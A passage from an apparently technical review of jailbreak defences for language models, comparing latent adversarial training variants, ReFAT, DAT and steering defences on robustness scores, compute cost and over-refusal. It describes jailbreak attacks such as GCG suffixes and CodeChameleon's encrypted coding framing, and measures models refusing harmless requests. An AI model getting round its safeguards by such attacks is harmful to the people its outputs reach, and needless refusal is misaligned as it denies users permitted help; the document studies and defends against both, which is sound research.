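DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from inpainting, the attack that most resembles its training data. On the other attacks it was about level with embedding-space training and MixAT. The inpainting result still matters, since these prompts are fluent text that broke every earlier defence, and the test requests came from a different benchmark. But it does not show that DAT protects against other natural rewordings, because the main comparison left out past-tense and translated prompts, the examples that motivated the work.

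The generated prompts and the embedding attack served different purposes. When training omitted the embedding attack, Best-of-N succeeded 88% of the time. Prompt quality also mattered. Training on the 16 best prompts per behaviour stopped 78% of inpainting attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 worst and 46% for a single good prompt. On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack worked on 18% of requests after DAT, compared with 75% after MixAT and 93% after embedding-space training.

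### Finding jailbroken states without a target

DAT and targeted LAT require a supply of harmful answers. In *Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues searched for jailbroken activations without using harmful answers. They then used these activations to train a steering defence, which adjusts the model's activations as it runs and leaves its weights unchanged.

They began with a weakness in AlphaSteer, an existing steering defence that learns from known jailbreaks. On Mistral-7B, AlphaSteer had an average StrongREJECT score of 35.66 against PAIR after training on GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, which evolves handwritten templates. With PAIR in the training set as well, the score was 7.77. (The score runs from 0 to 100 here and gives partial credit for partly useful harmful answers, so it is not quite a success rate.)

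To simulate unknown jailbreaks, their program learns a set of directions v to add at an early layer. Its objective, in slightly simplified notation, is

$$\max_{U,V}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\langle u, \Delta h_t(v)\rangle\big] - \lambda\big(\|U^\top U - I\|^2 + \|V^\top V - I\|^2\big)$$

Δh_t(v) is the change that v causes at a later layer t, and u is the direction in which that change should point. The first term rewards large changes that many prompts share, and the penalties keep the directions different from one another. Pushing a model hard away from its normal state on a request it refuses often makes it comply, even though no term in the formula measures harm. Of 128 directions, an average of 62 per request got a harmful answer from Llama-3-8B, and 94 from Mistral-7B.

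The defence is a small neural network f that gives each activation a score, high for refused requests and low for everything else. At each step, the program moves the activation uphill:

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\, \nabla f(h)$$

Training makes f steep around simulated jailbreaks, so that they move quickly towards refusal, and nearly flat around harmless requests, so that those hardly move. The search for directions adapts to the defence by also favouring places where f is still too flat. This search alternates with the training of f, as in other adversarial training.

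Averaged over six attacks, the score on Mistral-7B fell from 59.72 to 5.26, compared with 6.70 for Targeted LAT and 5.86 for AlphaSteer, which was trained on all six attacks. The averages were also close on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so the method's main achievement is matching defences that had seen the attacks or had harmful answers to train on. When Chen and colleagues let GCG optimise its suffix against the steered Mistral model, the score rose from 7.10 to 12.55. It rose to 15.54 when the attacker also sought out activations where the steering was weak. Both scores were still far below the original model's 63.34.

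They compared their untargeted search with one that pushes the model towards a fixed opening such as "sure, here is". To measure how realistic the simulated activations were, they found the ten main directions of variation among real jailbreak activations for each attack and computed the share of each simulated activation's squared length that lay in those directions. The untargeted search covered all six attacks increasingly well during training, while the targeted one levelled off early and ended with a worse safety score. They treat this measure as an aid to interpretation and not as causal proof, which is appropriate because it uses only the 20 best-matching simulated activations per attack, and coverage and robustness would both tend to rise during any successful training.

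### The argument about behavioural narrowness

In October 2026, the same first author and colleagues brought the idea back to fine-tuning in a preprint, *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They argue that earlier methods have "behavioral narrowness", meaning that the perturbations in training all make the model misbehave in much the same way. Real jailbreaks can lead models to comply directly, play a role, treat the request as hypothetical, write code or answer in another language. Targeted LAT pushes the model towards one prepared answer for each request. ReFAT switches off the refusal signal, after which the model mostly complies directly. A model trained to refuse only from those states may not refuse when it is about to write harmful code.

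The ReFAT failures that Yu and colleagues found fit this argument, since the successful suffixes led the model to answer in Italian or very casual English. On this view, DAT varies the prompts but still pushes them all towards fixed harmful answers.

The argument is less convincing when applied to a whole run of targeted LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues used a different harmful answer for each request, so the model was trained against many perturbations, even though each round targeted only one answer per request. Experiments would be needed to tell whether these perturbations amount to one kind of behaviour or many.

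### The nuclear-norm objective

Target-free LAT learns K directions at once, v₁ to v_K, each of length 1. The program adds λv_k to every token's activation at layer 10 and records how the activation at layer 20 changes. It averages that change over a batch of harmful requests to get a vector c_k, and puts the K vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix C. It then adjusts the directions to maximise the nuclear norm of C, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values:

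$$\|C\|_* = \sum_i \sigma_i, \qquad C = [c_1, \dots, c_K]$$

Singular values measure how far a matrix extends along each of its independent directions. With only two columns of lengths a and b at an angle φ, the nuclear norm has a simple form:

$$\|C\|_* = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\sin\varphi}$$

Suppose the first direction shifts layer 20 by (3, 0) and the second causes a shift of length 4. Only the direction of the second shift changes in this table:

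| Second shift | Angle to the first | Singular values | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0° | 5 and 0 | 5 |
| (2.4, 3.2) | 53° | 4.53 and 2.12 | 6.65 |
| (0, 4) | 90° | 4 and 3 | 7 |

The shifts are equally strong in all three rows, but the nuclear norm is highest when they are perpendicular. An objective that only added up squared lengths would give 25 in every row, so it would not favour different shifts over identical ones.

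The nuclear norm also increases with the length of the vectors. Doubling both vectors in the first row gives (6, 0) and (8, 0), which have a norm of 10, compared with 7 for the shorter perpendicular pair. The objective therefore encourages shifts in different directions but does not guarantee them.

Averaging over requests also favours directions that shift different requests in the same way. A direction that shifts two requests by (3, 0) each has an average shift of length 3, but one that shifts them by (3, 0) and (−3, 0) has an average of zero and gets no reward. In the steering paper, Chen and colleagues needed a reward for strong shifts and separate penalties for overlap, whereas the nuclear norm combines both goals in one quantity.

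Chen and colleagues also prove that a small step up the gradient of the nuclear norm raises every positive singular value by the same amount, which evens them out. They measure evenness by the effective rank, (Σσ)²/Σσ². For example, adding 1 to each of the singular values 4 and 1 raises the effective rank from 25/17 ≈ 1.47 to 49/29 ≈ 1.69. The proof assumes that the program can change C directly, but in practice it can change only the directions at layer 10, and their effect on C depends on the layers in between.

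A ten-step trace with 64 directions shows the difference. An answer counts as harmful here if its StrongREJECT score exceeds 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Semantic entropy is calculated by grouping a request's harmful answers by meaning, and it is higher when there are more groups or the groups are more even in size.

| Step | Effective rank of C | Share of answers that are harmful | Semantic entropy of harmful answers |
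|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.4 | 17% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 22.1 | 30% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 72% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 70% | 0.62 |
| 9 | 42.3 | 67% | 0.70 |

The random starting directions were the most varied but mostly failed to get harmful answers. The first step made the shifts stronger and much more alike, and later steps recovered part of the variety. The final entropy of 0.70 is modest. If it was calculated with the natural logarithm, it is about the entropy of two equally common groups (ln 2 ≈ 0.69). This suggests perhaps two main kinds of harmful answer per request, though a coarse grouping method might hide finer differences.

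### One training round

Each round starts from new random directions and takes ten steps to improve them on a batch of eight harmful requests. The program then updates low-rank adapters 20 times, with the directions held fixed, on the loss

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x, v_k) + \mathrm{KL}\big[p_0(\cdot \mid x_u)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_u, v_k)\big]$$

The first term trains the model to refuse harmful request x while direction v_k disturbs the model. The second term keeps the trained model's answer to harmless request x_u close to the original model's. Like ReFAT, the method has no away loss.

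Targeted LAT computes its harmless loss on unperturbed activations, but according to the formula, the program perturbs harmless requests as well. A model that refused whenever its activations looked unusual would therefore do badly on the second term, so the model has to decide based on the content of the request.

The perturbation strength λ was 1.5 for Llama-3 and Mistral and 15 for Qwen2.5, perhaps because the size of activations differs between models. In tests on Qwen2.5, robustness improved as λ rose to 15. Stronger perturbations produced more varied answers but fewer harmful ones, and a model trained on them was slightly less robust and refused more harmless requests.

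### Jailbreak scores against four earlier methods

Chen and colleagues compared target-free LAT with targeted LAT, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and DAT on three models, using the same adapter settings for every method. The table shows mean StrongREJECT scores, where lower is safer, and its last column is the plain average of the other seven columns. The CodeChameleon attack encrypts the request and presents it as a coding task.

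| Model and training | CodeChameleon | GCG | TAP | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | Few-shot | Multilingual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 23.34 | 49.94 | 34.31 | 38.81 | 25.68 | 18.27 | 15.78 | 29.4 |
| Targeted LAT | 19.87 | 6.90 | 17.74 | 6.92 | 7.55 | 5.78 | 6.42 | 10.2 |
| ReFAT | 18.94 | 6.24 | 15.05 | 4.47 | 6.81 | 4.83 | 5.88 | 8.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 20.16 | 4.98 | 16.37 | 5.50 | 5.34 | 5.02 | 5.61 | 9.0 |
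| DAT | 19.42 | 4.01 | 12.65 | 6.61 | 6.71 | 5.57 | 6.03 | 8.7 |
| Target-free LAT | 6.33 | 1.32 | 11.57 | 2.18 | 1.79 | 1.67 | 3.66 | 4.1 |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 22.34 | 29.79 | 21.20 | 3.04 | 11.44 | 12.16 | 9.97 | 15.7 |
| Targeted LAT | 19.24 | 4.54 | 7.82 | 1.12 | 2.54 | 6.75 | 4.21 | 6.6 |
| ReFAT | 18.73 | 5.66 | 9.09 | 1.64 | 2.25 | 8.21 | 4.58 | 7.2 |
| DeepRefusal | 19.11 | 3.97 | 8.84 | 1.12 | 1.94 | 7.59 | 4.33 | 6.7 |
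| DAT | 18.96 | 3.33 | 7.67 | 1.32 | 1.70 | 6.84 | 4.12 | 6.3 |
| Target-free LAT | 8.32 | 2.15 | 6.28 | 0.11 | 1.67 | 7.48 | 3.45 | 4.2 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 25.87 | 63.34 | 65.49 | 74.67 | 51.34 | 40.59 | 34.48 | 50.8 |
| Targeted LAT | 22.81 | 9.73 | 19.27 | 7.40 | 9.58 | 9.10 | 11.26 | 12.7 |
| ReFAT | 22.34 | 8.89 | 17.56 | 6.96 | 10.34 | 8.05 | 10.74 | 12.1 |
| DeepRefusal | 21.96 | 8.21 | 18.34 | 6.58 | 9.86 | 8.42 | 10.19 | 11.9 |
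| DAT | 21.41 | 7.94 | 14.08 | 6.21 | 9.11 | 7.96 | 9.87 | 10.9 |
| Target-free LAT | 8.88 | 3.15 | 11.24 | 0.30 | 3.98 | 3.24 | 6.20 | 5.3 |

The methods differ most clearly on CodeChameleon. The original Llama-3 model scored 22.34, and the four earlier defences barely helped, scoring between 18.73 and 19.24. Target-free LAT scored 8.32. Its developers attribute this to coding behaviours that the search brings out by itself, and some of the learned directions did make the model answer harmful requests in the style of code.

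On Llama-3, nearly three-quarters of target-free LAT's lead over DAT, the next best method, comes from the CodeChameleon attack. Averaged over the other six attacks, target-free LAT scored 3.5 and DAT 4.2. Few-shot attacks scored slightly higher against target-free LAT (7.48) than against targeted LAT (6.75) or DAT (6.84). On Qwen2.5 and Mistral, target-free LAT had the lowest score in every column. It also refused fewer borderline harmless requests than the other defences on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3, but not on Mistral.

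The baseline figures need some caution, because the two papers led by Chen report different scores for targeted LAT on these three models, even though their scores for the original models are nearly all identical. Against TAP on Mistral, targeted LAT scored 8.27 in the May paper and 19.27 in the October paper. Target-free LAT scored 11.24, which is worse than the May figure but better than the October one.

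Both papers report targeted LAT scores for fifteen of the same tests. Four of the scores are identical, and eight differ by a whole number of points, such as 1.40 and 7.40 for AutoDAN on Mistral, or 5.58 and 9.58 for GPTFuzz. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so at least one of the tables may contain errors. The size of the lead over targeted LAT is uncertain until another team repeats the comparison.

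### Does variety explain the improvement?

To test their explanation, Chen and colleagues learned 512 directions for Qwen2.5-7B. They then trained one version of the model with no perturbation, one with a single targeted direction, one with the 64 directions that differed most from each other, and one with all 512. They measured each version's jailbreak scores and how unlikely a refusal became when any of the 512 directions perturbed it.

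The model trained without perturbations fitted its training data fastest but was by far the least robust. Training against the single targeted direction helped somewhat. The version with 64 directions did as well on both measures as the one with 512, so the researchers conclude that the variety of directions matters, rather than their number.

The test supports only the weaker conclusion that 64 well-chosen directions are enough. It did not include 64 random directions or 64 similar ones, either of which would have separated the effect of variety from that of number. In the paper's tests of K, robustness improved most between 16 and 64 directions and changed little beyond that, so 64 random directions might also have matched all 512. The comparison with a single targeted direction changes both the number of directions and how the program finds them. The second measure also favours the versions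 trained on those 512 directions or a subset of them.

### Stated limits

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like other forms of LAT, only adds vectors to activations, so it explores only straight-line changes near the model's normal states. Real jailbreaks probably form a more complicated, curved region, which a finite set of directions can approximate only locally. They suggest trying adversaries that adapt to each input.

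Target-free LAT is less flexible than targeted LAT in that each of its directions is the same for every request and token in a round, whereas targeted LAT finds a separate perturbation for each token of each request. Target-free LAT gives up this flexibility to train against a greater variety of directions. The two methods could in principle work together, for example by starting a separate search for each request from several of the learned directions.

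## Compute cost and results in outside tests (2024 to 2026)

Latent and refusal-direction adversarial training need far less compute than R2D2's search over words. Published estimates of the reduction range from about 36-fold to 1,700-fold, mainly because researchers measure compute in different ways. Independent tests have shown more over-refusal than the developers' own tests did.

### Passes per update

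Researchers usually measure training compute in forward passes, which compute the model's output, and backward passes, which compute the gradients. Yu and colleagues list how many of each a method needs per model update. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total | Total relative to refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
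| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Embedding-space training | 11 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| LAT | 11 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| R2D2 | 2,566 | 6 | 2,572 | 1,286 |

The figure of 11 is ten passes for a ten-step attack plus one for the model update. R2D2's totals also include one forward and one backward pass for the model update, on top of the passes for its five GCG steps.

Attacking four layers takes no more passes than attacking one, because a single backward pass gives the gradient at every layer it reaches. A latent attack can take less compute than an attack on the embeddings, because activations below the first attacked layer don't change during the search. A program can store them and rerun only the layers above. If the lowest attacked layer is layer 8 of 32, ten attack steps take about as much compute as 7.5 steps through the whole model. The full method of Sheshadri and colleagues can't use this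 shortcut because it also perturbs the embeddings.

Yu and colleagues say that ReFAT needs 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning. Their settings suggest that the extra passes come from recomputing the refusal directions, which takes 64 prompts every four updates, or 16 per update. With a batch of 32 examples, that is half an extra forward pass. By the same reasoning, Gemma-7B, which they trained with a batch size of 8, would need two extra passes, for a total of three, but their table lists 1.5 for all three models. The extra passes process only prompts and not answers, so they are shorter than a full training pass, and ReFAT takes little compute by either figure.

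### Is ReFAT 1,700 times cheaper?

Yu and colleagues claim that ReFAT is on average 1,700 times cheaper than R2D2 and 10 times cheaper than LAT and embedding-space training, counting forward and backward passes together. Their own figures don't support the first number on that basis. This table shows how many times more passes each method needs than ReFAT:

| Method | Forward passes only | Backward passes only | All passes | All passes, backward counted double |
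|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 1,711 | 6 | 1,029 | 737 |
| LAT or embedding-space training | 7.3 | 11 | 8.8 | 9.4 |

The 1,700 figure matches a count of forward passes alone. Counting all passes gives about 1,030, and the ratio drops further if a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb. The claimed tenfold saving over LAT is close to right whenever both kinds of pass are counted.

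These figures also exclude the compute needed to prepare training data. ReFAT uses less here too, because it needs no harmful answers, whereas DAT requires generating around 100,000 prompts and testing them all on the model before training begins.

### Passes and GPU hours

Sheshadri and colleagues counted all the passes in a whole training run. R2D2 used 6,558 times as many as refusal training, and their own method, LAT, used 9 times as many, a ratio of about 730. However, R2D2 used only about 36 times as many GPU hours as LAT, so an average pass in R2D2 must have taken about a twentieth of the GPU time of an average pass in LAT.

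The main reason is probably batching. Each of the 512 candidate prompts in a GCG step counts as a separate pass, although a GPU can process many of them at once. Almost all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which are faster and need less memory because the program doesn't have to keep the intermediate values for computing gradients. GCG also scores only the opening of a harmful answer, while LAT has to process whole answers.

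GPU hours are the better guide to what a developer would pay. Sheshadri and colleagues report that every training run took less than 12 hours, with R2D2 on eight GPUs and the other methods on one. That puts R2D2 under 96 GPU hours and LAT, which used 36 times fewer, under 3. The original R2D2 run by Mazeika and colleagues took 128 GPU hours.

At this scale, ReFAT could save a developer at most two or three GPU hours per run compared with LAT. Testing the trained model can take far more GPU time. If one GCG test case takes 20 minutes, as Mazeika and colleagues measured for a 7-billion-parameter model, attacking 400 requests takes about 133 GPU hours, more than training R2D2 took. The difference in training compute would matter more for much larger models, or for developers who must repeat the training many times to find good settings. LAT is more likely to need repeated runs because its results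 depend heavily on the choice of layers and bound.

### Why the R2D2 figures disagree

According to per-update figures from Yu and colleagues, R2D2 takes 1,286 times as much compute as refusal training. The whole-run figure from Sheshadri and colleagues is about five times higher. The per-update figure measures the compute needed to train on one attacked prompt, so it doesn't depend on the length of the run. The whole-run figure also depends on how many prompts each method processes. The two figures would agree if the R2D2 run had processed about five times as many attacked prompts as the refusal-training run.

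LAT takes 11 times as much compute as refusal training when counted per update and 9 times as much when counted over the whole run. Harmless conversations could explain the gap, because they add the same unattacked passes to both methods, which lowers the ratio. The figure of 11 was also not measured on a LAT run, because Yu and colleagues tested a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had already trained.

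### Reusing each perturbation

LAT becomes cheaper if the trainer updates the model several times against the same perturbation. With S attack steps for every U updates, the number of forward passes per update is

$$\frac{S+U}{U} = 1 + \frac{S}{U}$$

and the number of backward passes is the same. The formula gives these costs for three published settings:

| Setting | Attack steps | Updates per attack | Forward passes per update | Backward passes per update |
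|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count by Yu and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | 16 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The second setting uses more attack steps than the first but less than half as much compute per update. Measured this way, LAT takes four times as much compute as ReFAT, instead of nearly nine times. Without reuse, 16 attack steps would need 17 forward and 17 backward passes per update. None of these papers measures how much robustness a model loses by training against a slightly outdated perturbation.

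Target-free LAT reuses its directions even more, with 20 updates after every ten-step search. In their October 2026 preprint, Chen and colleagues divide the 20 passes of a ten-step search by the 64 directions it produces to get 0.31 passes per perturbation, compared with 20 for targeted LAT and 1 for ReFAT.

The comparison is uneven because it counts a batch of 64 directions as one pass. Targeted LAT can also attack 64 requests in a batch, and would then take 0.31 passes per perturbation too. If each combination of request and direction counts separately, as in the totals of Sheshadri and colleagues, target-free LAT appears to need much more computation. Each search step runs 8 requests with 64 directions, or 512 combinations, so a ten-step search takes 5,120 forward and 5,120 backward passes, or 256 of each per update when spread over 20 updates. These passes are shorter than full ones because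 the search only needs the network up to layer 20 and doesn't process any answers.

Chen and colleagues also measured how long it takes to build one perturbation:

| Method | Passes by their count | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted LAT | 20 | 0.85 seconds |
| ReFAT | 1 | 0.24 seconds |
| Target-free LAT | 0.31 | 0.012 seconds |

All 64 directions take about 0.77 seconds at 0.012 seconds each, slightly less than one targeted perturbation. Batching therefore saves a lot of time, but Chen and colleagues note that it needs about 64 times as much memory for activations during the search. The time for ReFAT also understates its advantage, because it uses the same directions for every harmful request over four updates.

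### Over-refusal on XSTest and MMLU

A cheap defence is of little use if it makes the model refuse ordinary questions. Yu and colleagues tested over-refusal on 100 of XSTest's harmless but dangerous-sounding requests. These are the percentages that each model answered:

| Model | Original | Refusal training | R2D2 | Embedding-space training | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.2 | 96.4 | 90.2 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
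| Mistral-7B | 92.4 | 88.4 | 80.0 | 83.6 | not tested | 88.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 89.2 | 88.4 | not tested | 87.9 | not tested | 88.7 |

R2D2 caused the most over-refusal on both models trained with it. ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction during training, did not add to over-refusal on this test. The Llama-3 models trained with LAT and ReFAT both answered slightly more requests than the original Llama-3. The gap between LAT and ReFAT is far too small to rank them, because the standard error for 100 requests with a 98% success rate is about 1.4 points.

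The test is also easy for Llama-3, since the original model already answered 97.2% of the requests. Yu and colleagues trained ReFAT and the baselines on 150 other XSTest requests, which may have helped the weaker models. This training isn't necessary for a high score on Llama-3, because they used the released LAT model, which hadn't been trained on XSTest, and it still scored 98.0%.

They also counted refusals on 5,700 MMLU questions, which give a model no reason to refuse. With ReFAT, Llama-3 refused 0 questions, Mistral 2 and Gemma 6. With embedding-space training, they refused 0, 11 and 15 respectively. With R2D2, Llama-3 refused 14 and Mistral 10, far fewer than the 308 refusals that Xhonneux and colleagues had counted for Zephyr trained with R2D2. These counts show that the models do not refuse nearly everything, but exam questions are a poor test of how a model treats harmless requests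 that resemble harmful ones.

### Over-refusal on OR-Bench

OR-Bench is a harder test, made of harmless requests that are close in meaning to harmful ones. Chen and colleagues trained five defences on three models and measured the percentage of OR-Bench requests that each one refused:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.58 | 9.97 | 1.21 |
| Targeted LAT | 21.51 | 38.44 | 4.67 |
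| ReFAT | 16.72 | 29.87 | 3.63 |
| DeepRefusal | 18.09 | 32.33 | 3.92 |
| DAT | 15.35 | 27.43 | 3.33 |
| Target-free LAT | 12.48 | 19.52 | 4.15 |

On Llama-3, the refusal rate nearly quadrupled after targeted LAT and tripled after ReFAT. Mistral refused few requests under any of the defences, perhaps because it refused so few to begin with.

However, the figures for the four earlier defences follow a pattern that separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce. On each of Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Mistral, the refusal rate is 3.86 times the original model's with targeted LAT, 3.00 times with ReFAT, 3.24 times with DeepRefusal and 2.75 times with DAT. Each defence's multiple reproduces all three of its published rates to the second decimal place. Target-free LAT shows no such pattern, with multiples of 2.24, 1.96 and 3.43.

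Results from training runs on different models vary too much for this to be chance. Some of the baseline rates may therefore not be independent measurements, and the table can't show how over-refusal differs between models for those four methods. The table is also weak evidence for the ranking of the methods, since the same ranking on three models may come from measurements on only one.

A large increase on Llama-3 is still plausible. DeepRefusal's developers reported over-refusal of 28.5% on the same model, close to the 32.33% here, though the two tests may have used different requests. LAT results also vary widely between tests. Versions of Llama-3 trained with targeted LAT answered 99.8% of harmless requests in the test by Sheshadri and colleagues, 98.0% on XSTest and about 61.6% on OR-Bench. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models behind the first two figures, and Chen and colleagues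 trained the third with their own data and adapter settings, so part of the difference may come from training.

The OR-Bench comparison, like the XSTest one, may understate over-refusal on unfamiliar requests, because Chen and colleagues' training data included 1,000 other OR-Bench requests. They do not say whether every baseline was trained on those requests. If only target-free LAT was, part of its advantage would come from the data.

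### General ability in the same comparison

Chen and colleagues also measured average accuracy on three standard tests: ARC-Challenge (science questions), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and TruthfulQA.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.4 | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| Targeted LAT | 75.1 | 61.9 | 56.8 |
| ReFAT | 74.0 | 61.5 | 56.4 |
| Target-free LAT | 76.8 | 63.1 | 57.3 |

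ReFAT lost slightly more accuracy than targeted LAT on all three models. Yu and colleagues had found the opposite on Llama-3, using MMLU. The two comparisons used different tests and different LAT models, so they don't show which method better preserves general ability. The losses were modest in both comparisons, except on Qwen2.5, where each method lowered accuracy by four to five points.

Chen and colleagues also found a small drop in the quality of ordinary answers. On AlpacaEval, a judge compares a trained model's answers with the original model's, so 50% means equal quality. Targeted LAT scored 46.3% to 47.5%, and ReFAT scored 46.9% to 47.9%.

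### LAT against a sparse-autoencoder defence

The best independent test of LAT on a range of models comes from a team at Apple and ETH Zurich. In February 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* introduced a defence called CC-Delta and used LAT as one of the baselines. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. CC-Delta works in four steps:

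1. Take a harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak template.
2. Compare the features on the tokens of the request with and without the template around them.
3. Use statistical tests to find features that the templates consistently change.
4. While the model answers, shift those features back towards their values without the template.

CC-Delta does not change the model's weights, so a developer can adjust how many features to shift, and how far, without retraining. With LAT, a developer who wants a different balance between safety and usefulness has to train the model again.

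The team tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They combined 808 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and AdvBench with 12 attacks. Six attacks inserted the request word for word into a template, and six rewrote it, for example as an appeal to an authority. Half of the requests were used for testing, which gave 4,848 jailbreak prompts. The safety score was 1 minus the average harmfulness rating from two StrongREJECT judges. The usefulness score was the average of MMLU, IFEval (a test of following precise instructions) and a fluency rating of the model's answers.

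LAT made three of the four models safer than CC-Delta did. On Llama-3.1-8B the two methods were about equally safe, but CC-Delta preserved much more of the model's usefulness. The comparison shows that LAT can protect models its developers had not tried, against attacks absent from its training. CC-Delta had an advantage against the attacks because the team chose its features using five of the 12 attack types.

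LAT trained on about twice as much data as CC-Delta, which could have helped it. But the team tried many settings of CC-Delta and reported the safest one at each level of lost usefulness, while LAT had a single setting, which may have favoured CC-Delta. The published LAT settings are also the same for all four models, so the deepest attack is always at layer 24, which is near the end of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers but only a little past the middle of Gemma 2 9B's 42. A separate search for each model might have improved LAT's results, particularly its usefulness on Llama-3.1-8B.

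LAT compared well with the study's other fine-tuning defence, Circuit Breakers, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful content point in a different direction from those of the original model. Circuit Breakers generally did worst of the methods because its answers became incoherent, with fluency near zero on every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The team measured fluency on answers to harmful requests, where refusals score well only if they are clear.

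Across the four models, scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, also fell roughly in line with gains in safety, while CC-Delta could raise safety considerably with little effect on MMLU. This suggests that comparing defences only on MMLU, as some of the LAT and ReFAT evaluations do, may miss the ability that defences damage most.

LAT takes a few GPU hours of training and adds no compute when the model answers. CC-Delta needs a sparse autoencoder already trained for the model, and it intervenes on every token the model generates. On Llama-3.1-8B, running the autoencoder took 2.2 milliseconds per token. For fixed settings, however, the whole operation is equivalent to adding one precomputed vector to the residual stream, which took 0.076 milliseconds per token, about 29 times less.

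## Did interpretability findings guide the designs?

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, and latent adversarial training disturbs them, so it is easy to assume that the research led to the defences. For some of the methods it did not. An interpretability finding is a claim, backed by evidence, about how a model works internally, such as Arditi and colleagues' claim that one direction controls refusal. Three questions help to show whether a finding guided a design:

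1. Timing: did researchers publish the finding before the design?
2. Content: does the design use what the finding claims, so that a different finding would have led to a different method?
3. Gain: does the method do better than a version built without the finding?

The answer to the question about gain depends on the comparison:

| Compare the method with | What a better result would show |
|---|---|
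| The same training with no perturbation | Disturbing the activations helps |
| The same training with an unrelated direction | The direction from the finding matters |
| Training that searches for its perturbation by gradient descent | The finding is worth more than a search |

### Latent adversarial training

Untargeted LAT can't have been based on the refusal direction, because Casper and colleagues published it in March 2024, a month before Arditi and colleagues previewed their result. Casper's group relied on a general argument that inner layers represent inputs more abstractly, and they chose the layer to perturb by trial.

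Targeted LAT appeared in July 2024, after the refusal direction was described, but uses nothing specific to it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite interpretability research, along with work on continual learning and fine-tuning, as evidence that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially. One of the studies they cite likens fine-tuning to changing a "wrapper" around a stable set of abilities. They also mention papers that steer models by perturbing their activations, and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had trained a model against those perturbations, which ReFAT did two months later.

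None of this interpretability research determines how the algorithm works. PGD finds the perturbations, and Sheshadri and colleagues made the other design choices by trial, including their rule of thumb of perturbing four evenly spaced layers. If the studies they cite had found that fine-tuning changes models deeply, targeted LAT would have been less well motivated, but the method could have been the same.

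The results also don't show that LAT removes the "neural circuitry responsible for unwanted behaviors", which Sheshadri and colleagues had hypothesised. To test that, they would have had to locate the circuitry before training and look for it afterwards, because removal and stronger suppression can produce the same behaviour.

### ReFAT

ReFAT clearly meets the conditions on timing and content. Arditi and colleagues published the refusal direction months before Yu and colleagues proposed training with it removed. Yu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks suppress the direction, and they present this finding before the method. That doesn't prove they worked in that order, but Arditi and colleagues' earlier publication is enough to meet the timing condition. The perturbation removes the direction itself, so a different finding would have led to a different perturbation.

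Only the removal probability and the range of layers came from testing variants instead of from the finding.

The gain from using the interpretability finding is harder to judge. ReFAT did much better than refusal training on the same data, but that comparison shows only that disturbing the activations helps. Embedding-space training is a more demanding comparison because it finds its perturbations by gradient search and uses no interpretability finding. Relative to refusal training, it reduced GCG's success rate by about 92% as much as ReFAT did on Mistral and Gemma, and by slightly more than ReFAT did on Llama-3. Against PAIR, it achieved 70% to 75% of ReFAT's reduction on Llama-3 and Gemma, but no reduction on Mistral. The finding therefore added little against GCG beyond what a search provides. It may have helped against PAIR, although Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT and left the baselines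 at their default settings.

Chen and colleagues later compared ReFAT with targeted LAT. Across seven attacks on three models, the two methods' jailbreak scores never differed by more than 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, and ReFAT had the lower score in 15 of the 21 comparisons. If these figures are sound, using the refusal direction gives about the same robustness as a gradient search. However, some of the preprint's baseline figures may not be independent measurements.

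The clearest advantages left are a small saving in compute and resistance to the ablation attack, which closely resembles ReFAT's own training perturbation.

### The missing control

ReFAT has not been compared with the same training using an unrelated direction, because Yu and colleagues used random vectors only to rank attacks, not to train a model.

Removing a random direction would be too weak a control. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the removed component would typically be only about 1.6% as long as the activation. This would barely affect the model, and the run would amount to ordinary refusal training. A fairer control would subtract a random vector as long as the refusal direction. An even better one would subtract the difference in means between two groups of prompts that differ in something unrelated to harm, such as questions and instructions. That vector would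 have a realistic direction as well as a realistic length.

A random direction would probably do worse than the refusal direction, but related experiments can't show by how much. Casper and colleagues found that LAT did better than random noise in the same layer. In the target-free LAT experiments, random directions made the model give harmful answers only 17% of the time, compared with about 70% after a few steps of optimisation. Both results suggest that random perturbations work poorly for adversarial training. But Xhonneux and colleagues found that perturbing the embeddings with a single gradient step was enough to train a fairly robust model, so the perturbation may not have to be precise.

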